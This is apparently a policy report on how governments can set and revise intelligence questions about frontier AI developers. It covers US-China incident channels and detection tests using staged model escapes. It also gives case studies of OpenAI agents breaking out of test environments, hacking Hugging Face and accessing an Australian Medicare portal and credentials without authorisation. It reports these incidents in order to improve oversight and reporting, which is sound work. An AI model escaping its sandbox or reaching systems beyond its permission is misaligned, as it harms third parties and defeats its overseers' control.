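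Some of this collection could cause a crisis. If a Chinese developer finds an intruder in its systems, it cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to read files or to sabotage a training run. After the summer of 2026, it might also suspect runaway American AI agents. Officials could reduce the danger by requiring senior approval before anyone enters systems that control training or a data centre's power, and by using a less intrusive source whenever one would answer the question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has proposed research into a related danger, that the agencies' own use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation, for example through analysis that fails to weigh alternative explanations.

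Analysts can make that mistake without AI. Mirror-imaging means assuming a rival thinks and acts as you would. American developers say openly that they want to automate AI research, so an American analyst may assume every Chinese developer has the same plan and read each purchase of chips as evidence for it. A Chinese company might care more about selling cheap models to factories. The analyst could also make the opposite mistake, assuming a Chinese company simply follows government orders when it behaves much like a start-up in California. One check is to have someone write down what the company would do if it had ordinary commercial aims, then look for facts that would distinguish this from the alarming explanation.

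Alarm about a rival can also make a race worse. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The American build-up went ahead anyway. With AI, an exaggerated estimate of Chinese progress could persuade Washington to shorten safety testing. Chinese officials might notice and do the same, which would seem to confirm the estimate.

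Underestimating foreign developers is dangerous too. The Institute for Progress puts the Chinese lag at about eight months. In August it expected a model as capable as Mythos to be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026. Hospitals and power companies that planned for a two-year lag would not be ready. Analysts should therefore give ministers a range, such as "four to twelve months", and state which decision would change at each end.

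Guest and his IAPS colleague Joe O'Brien add that a focus on winning the race plays down the danger to both countries from powerful AI systems that no human controls. A government whose intelligence requirements cover only how close China is will learn little about whether Chinese developers can keep control of their agents, and would have to guess if it ever wanted to negotiate about that.

### States without a frontier developer

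Governments without a frontier developer usually can't intercept many foreign communications either, but they can learn a good deal about foreign models from public information. The U.S. federal government expects foreign adversaries to soon have the dangerous capabilities that American frontier models have now. A smaller state can apply the same reasoning to criminals. If the best American model on the market can break into a common hospital records system, and freely downloadable models are about eight months behind, the health ministry has roughly eight months to repair the system, or possibly less if the company's safeguards fail.

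Allies can supply some of the rest. The four allies with which ODNI may share a version of its priorities can at least learn what the United States is looking for. But an ally's own aims can affect what it shares. The United States wants partner countries to adopt its export controls, so American officials have a reason to share alarming evidence about China and withhold evidence of weaknesses in American models. To judge the evidence it receives, a country can ask how confident the analysts are, or repeat a test that does not depend on a secret source.

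Shared testing can help small institutes learn about developers abroad. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science brings together governments that have AI institutes. Its members have jointly tested models in about ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. A developer may test its safeguards thoroughly in English but hardly at all in Swahili, so a government whose citizens speak Swahili may have to find the failures itself. The Institute for Progress wants the network to work with institutes in other countries, including China, on guidelines for managing risk and ways to verify them.

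The *International AI Safety Report* is useful background for a government with only a few specialists, because researchers from many countries have already weighed the published evidence. It cannot settle whether a minister should buy a particular model next month. That decision requires a test on her own systems, which a university or a neighbouring country's institute might run.

Some of these states also have more power than they realise. Thailand has no frontier developer, but it can require data centre owners there to say who rents their chips. The Netherlands licenses exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. The Institute for Progress notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries, and that any system for verifying an agreement would have to include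 it. A host country that asked data centre owners to report every customer using more than 10,000 advanced chips would have information that the American and Chinese governments both want, and could exchange it for test results or warnings.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

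The channel could be most valuable in the first hours of an incident. Suppose hundreds of AI agents attack a Chinese bank from servers in Virginia. Chinese officials would need to know whether the attack was an American operation, a crime or an accident, and who could stop it. An American official could tell them that the US government had not ordered it and name someone who could shut down the servers. Beijing might not believe the denial, but it could check that the contact was real, because the attack would end when that person shut down the servers.

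But a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and that it discovered on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese and the Chinese government had called on 14 July, an honest American official could have said only that he was not aware of any operation. The channel therefore depends on how quickly developers in each country detect incidents and report them to their own government.

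Either side can also decline to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Both governments will probably report less than they know, and even asking a question can reveal information. If American officials ask about a particular attack, Chinese officials learn that the United States detected it, and perhaps how.

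For the same reasons, the channel is unlikely to provide reliable answers about how many chips a developer has, how much of its research is done by AI systems or what its government intends. The Institute for Progress suggests using the wider dialogue to develop common guidelines for managing automated AI research and to discuss which verification methods each side might accept. There is some precedent for common rules, since companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Nobody can yet verify compliance with such rules from outside, so intelligence agencies would have to do any checking. If the intelligence authorization bill became law, the Director of National Intelligence would have to assess the risks at least 90 days before the United States joined any AI agreement with a foreign government.

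Before an emergency, the two governments could agree on a short form for the first message that covers when the incident began, which systems it affects, whether it is continuing, and which engineer can stop it. None of these items requires a company to reveal how it trained a model. The governments could also rehearse with an invented incident twice a year, which would show how long each side takes to find the right engineer.

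## Reviewing and revising the questions

Officials will choose some questions badly, and others will go out of date as models improve or ministers change their plans. Officials can identify these questions by comparing what they know at the start of the work with what they know at the end, as officials did in Colby's test.

The baseline form that the Director of Central Intelligence issued in 1974 had separate sections for what the agencies knew, what they planned to report and what they planned to collect. Officials had to complete the section on knowledge before the other two. This order is worth keeping, because an agency that starts by listing its current work will tend to notice only the gaps that work already fills.

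At the end of the period, a reviewer from outside the team that did the work should retire, rewrite or keep the question. She should retire it if the evidence satisfies the closing rule or if no answer could now change the decision. She should rewrite it if officials have answered only part of it or found that it measures the wrong thing. She can keep it unchanged if it is unanswered and the decision is still open, but she should then write down what the collectors will do differently, since the same plan will probably fail again.

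### A worked example

The table below adapts Colby's form to one question about an invented developer: "If one of the company's models reaches a system outside its test environment, will the company notice within 24 hours?" The minister must decide by 30 June whether to ask the company to train and test its models without live internet access. Officials will close the question as "yes" if the company notices at least 18 of 20 staged escapes within 24 hours, "no" if it notices 10 or fewer, and "unresolved" otherwise.

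| | Baseline report, 1 April | Performance report, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company monitors its tests. Last year it reported two escapes, which it had found after three days and 40 days. | The company noticed 14 of 20 staged escapes within a day: nine of ten in testing and five of ten in training. |
| Gaps | How many escapes it missed, and whether it monitors training as closely as testing | Why it missed half the escapes in training |
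| Plan and result | An outside team will stage the escapes by 31 May. The company will hand over its monitoring records by 1 May. | The team finished on time. The records arrived three weeks late and covered only testing. |
| Responsibility | A named government tester and the company's head of security | The tester did what she had promised. The head of security did part of it. |
| Effort | 24 person-weeks | 31 person-weeks |
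| Usefulness | The minister needs an answer before 30 June. | She can decide about training, but would have liked separate targets for training and testing. |
| Next step | Review on 10 June | Rewrite the question to cover only training, with an answer due by 1 September. Check testing again in a year. |

The overall result is "unresolved", but the minister still has good reason to ask the company to cut off internet access during training. Officials keep the question about testing because ten trials are too few to settle it. A company that notices only 70% of escapes would still notice at least nine of the ten about 15% of the time.

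### How often to review

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows about 1.7 times in a quarter, 2.8 times in six months and 8 times in a year. With the seven-month doubling time that the Institute for Progress cites for software tasks, it grows about 1.3, 1.8 and 3.3 times over the same periods. An official who reviews a question about a capability once a year could be relying on a figure that is an eighth of the true one if the doubling time is four months.

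The right interval also depends on how close the capability is to the level at which the government would act, and how long acting would take:

months until the next review = *d* × log₂(threshold ÷ latest reading) − months needed to act − months needed for the review

Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The safeguards take five months to install and the review takes one. If the latest reading is five hours and the doubling time is four months, the model is three doublings, or 12 months, from the threshold. Officials can wait six months before starting the next review. If the reading is ten hours, they can wait only two. At 20 hours, the threshold is four months away, so the government should have started installing the safeguards a month ago.

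With a seven-month doubling time, officials with a reading of ten hours could wait eight months instead of two. If they don't know which rate is right, they should use the faster one, because reviewing too late may leave no time to install the safeguards, while reviewing too early wastes some staff time.

The answers to many of the other questions change more slowly. Officials might check once a year who can stop a training run, and every six months what a foreign data centre is using its chips for. Reviewing all 72 questions about six developers every quarter would mean 288 reviews a year. At two days each, that would take 576 working days, or more than two and a half full-time staff. If officials reviewed 12 questions quarterly, 30 twice a year and 30 annually, they would do 138 reviews, which would take less than half the time.

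Some events should bring a review forward, such as a developer starting to use a much stronger model internally, a company withdrawing access, or a test becoming too easy to be informative. After a serious incident at one developer, officials should ask the other developers the same question, and ask whether anything similar has happened before. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its earlier training and testing records and found that its models had also got into an Australian government system. Any government could have asked for such a search when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, but published accounts do not record any Australian official doing so.

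An early review should cover only the questions that the event affects. If early reviews covered every question, officials would have spent much of the summer of 2026 rewriting the whole list.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company had asked the model to use published figures to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. It also found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies.

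Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the access. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August, which would have cut the 84-day delay by 26 days. OpenAI may have found the breach earlier in August, but even if it did so on 1 August, the rule would have saved only 37 days, because most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach.

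Companies can report only what they notice, so governments also need a rule about detection. They could require developers to check their records of training and testing within a week, then report anything suspicious within 72 hours. If the checks worked, the longest delay would be about ten days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff. Officials could test that claim with staged escapes like those in the worked example.

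The 72 hours should start when staff first suspect a breach. Otherwise, a company could postpone its deadline by continuing to investigate. Governments would receive more false alarms, which OpenAI now seems willing to accept. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

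The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI sent its email to a public address for reporting security problems, and Services Australia did not read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September, nine days after the email. If developers had to report within ten days, delays like these would make up a large part of the total delay. A round-the-clock contact for developers would cost little and could also be responsible for telling the institute.

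Officials should also expect the first report to contain mistakes. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. A briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. But OpenAI later said in a public statement that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Officials should therefore date every version of an answer and ask for an update a few days later.

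### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had earlier warnings of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models being tested were reaching the open internet. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report also dates an outage caused by agents to early July.

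*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai for Reuters, gives a more detailed account of the following weeks, based partly on unnamed sources. OpenAI said there were "several inaccuracies" in the report but did not specify them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes what Hugging Face disclosed.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face and others knew | Source |
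|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to June | Staff had seen models reach the internet during tests, and an alert had followed | No public sign that anyone outside knew | The Next Web |
| About 9 July | It had apparently not noticed an agent trying to leave its test environment | No public sign that anyone outside knew | Satter and colleagues |
| 11–13 July | It had apparently not noticed the break-in | Hugging Face was under attack | Satter and colleagues |
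| 16 July | It had apparently not connected its agent with the attack | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent and said it had told law enforcement | The Record and Satter and colleagues |
| About 20 July | By now it knew its agent was responsible | Hugging Face had its first contact with OpenAI about the attack | Satter and colleagues |
| 21 July | It disclosed its role | The public knew who was responsible | Satter and colleagues |

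Satter and colleagues report that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, but they do not give the exact date. If OpenAI found out around 20 July, disclosing its role the next day would have easily met a 72-hour deadline. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and told the authorities without knowing who was responsible.

A rule requiring companies to report near-misses could have helped much more. If OpenAI had reported what its staff saw in late May, the government could have known in early June, more than a month before the break-in and about two weeks before the Medicare access. But a report would have achieved little unless officials had already decided how to respond to one. OpenAI itself had the information and still let the evaluation continue.

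Hugging Face also had to revise its first notice. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content on 27 July and corrected its account of third parties' involvement on 30 July. An official who closed the question on 16 July would have missed both changes.

### Working out what went wrong

After a surprise, officials need to know which part of the process failed, because each fault needs a different remedy. If they asked the wrong question, for example, hiring more collectors will only get them more information about the wrong subject.

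Reviewers can start with the list of questions as it stood before the event and imagine that officials had a complete and correct answer to each one. If officials would still have been surprised, the list lacked the right question. If one of the answers would have warned them, reviewers can look for the stage at which it failed to reach them.

| Fault | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
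| Wrong question | Correct answers to everything on the list would not have given a warning | Rewrite the question |
| Failed collection | Officials asked the right question, and someone had the facts, but officials never got them | Seek better access or another source |
| Failed analysis | Officials had the facts but misread them or did not connect them | Use different specialists, or have a second team check the reasoning |
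| Ignored warning | Someone with the power to act received a clear warning in time | Agree in advance what will trigger action, and who will take it |

Reviewing the questions requires dated records of what officials asked, what they received, what they wrote and who read it. Without these records, nobody can settle a dispute between a minister and an analyst over whether he warned her.

Sometimes nobody could reasonably have given a warning. Abdalla recounts that after the Egyptian uprising of 2011, Senator Dianne Feinstein asked whether anyone in American intelligence had been watching the internet. Representative Mike Rogers replied that people should be realistic about how well the agencies can predict what millions of people will do. Reviewers should therefore check whether the decisive fact existed before the event, and whether anyone could have obtained it.

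In the Medicare case, the answer depends on whether reviewers ask why the breach happened or why the government learned of it so late. Before the breach, Australia's Department of Home Affairs had warned of a "vulnerability storm" as AI made known weaknesses and old systems more dangerous. The warning appeared in *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, an advisory under the Protective Security Policy Framework. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department advised agencies to fix long-neglected security fundamentals.

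That was a sensible instruction. The officials' question was good enough for preventing the breach, because if they had known exactly how secure every agency's systems were, they might have found and repaired the weakness in the Medicare portal. They also had some warning, since an audit had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective, according to CyberMaterial.

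But officials could have known everything about the agencies' defences and still not known that OpenAI's model had already got in. They also needed to ask developers what their models had done to Australian systems during training and tests. They had a chance to ask OpenAI in early September, when Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles travelled to California to meet its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). By then, OpenAI had known about the breach for about three weeks. The published accounts do not show whether Altman knew about it or whether Marles asked him.

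Collection probably failed as well, because the government did not detect the intrusion on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why.

The analysis after OpenAI's email arrived also had a weakness. Services Australia rated the incident "low" impact, which was reasonable if the only question was how much sensitive data the model had reached. But the rating took little account of an AI system breaking into a government service without anyone telling it to. By late October, the ASD was asking a broader question. Its annual threat report mentioned new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

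The evidence from before the Hugging Face breach suggests that OpenAI ignored a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. To confirm this, investigators would need to know who received the June alert and whether that person had authority to stop the tests. If the person lacked that authority, OpenAI would need to change who gets such alerts, because better monitoring would only send more of them to someone who couldn't stop the tests.

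The US government is harder to judge. Nobody has published a list of what it was asking developers in May and June, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked the wrong question or asked the right one and got no answer.

The dates an investigation covers can also affect its conclusion. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period suited a study of how the agents worked together, but it left out the signs in May and June. An investigation into why the government had no warning should begin with the earliest sign that anyone noticed. Egan and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the US government set up a way to review AI incidents and learn from them. If a government body did these reviews, it could set the dates itself instead of leaving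 the choice to the company.

### When revision makes the list worse

Officials have a reason to add questions after each incident but no obvious reason to remove any. If each quarterly review adds five questions and retires two, a list of 72 will grow to 108 in three years, and a staff of 40 will go from more than half a person per question to about a third. Officials can prevent this by giving every question an expiry date and requiring someone to argue for its renewal. A question about a rare danger could then lapse simply because nothing has happened yet. Reviewing the expired questions once a year would reduce that risk and take a few days' work.

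Companies can also learn to meet a target without solving the problem behind it. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incident reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare breach was not among them, although the company had known about it for a month. The omission appears to have been consistent with the framework, which sets a slower reporting process for cases affecting third parties, for security reasons. But an official who counted published reports would have recorded six and missed the Medicare breach, the incident that mattered most to Australia.

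Penalties could make this worse. The Australian government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If only late reports were punished and the deadline ran from discovery, a company could lower its risk of a penalty by looking less carefully for incidents. Officials should therefore measure the time from incident to report, compare companies' reports with those from victims, and stage some escapes without warning. This takes more staff, and developers will object to unannounced tests. Officials would at least have to agree safety limits with them beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a staged escape for a real attack.

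Changing the questions too often makes the answers hard to compare over time. Suppose a government first counts only incidents that injure someone, then starts counting any unauthorised access. A developer's total might rise from 2 to 30 even though its models behave as before. Officials could keep a small core of questions unchanged for three years and revise the rest freely, though they will sometimes have to keep asking a core question they could now write better. If they must change a core definition, developers can report under both versions for two quarters, which means doing some work twice.

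Secrecy can make all these faults harder to find. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November Albanese published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, all of which the government accepted. The government did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers studied the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach or only the 29 days afterwards.

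Much of what the public knows about the government's own delays comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Governments could make this kind of check routine by letting a few security-cleared outsiders read the baseline and performance reports and publish their judgement. Egan and colleagues also want officials to report regularly to Congress on emerging AI risks. Adding readers would increase the risk of a leak, and officials might write less frankly if they expected critics to read their work. A government that considered those risks too great could still publish when each incident happened, when the company discovered it, when the company reported it and when the government acted. Those dates would rarely help an attacker once the company had fixed the weakness.
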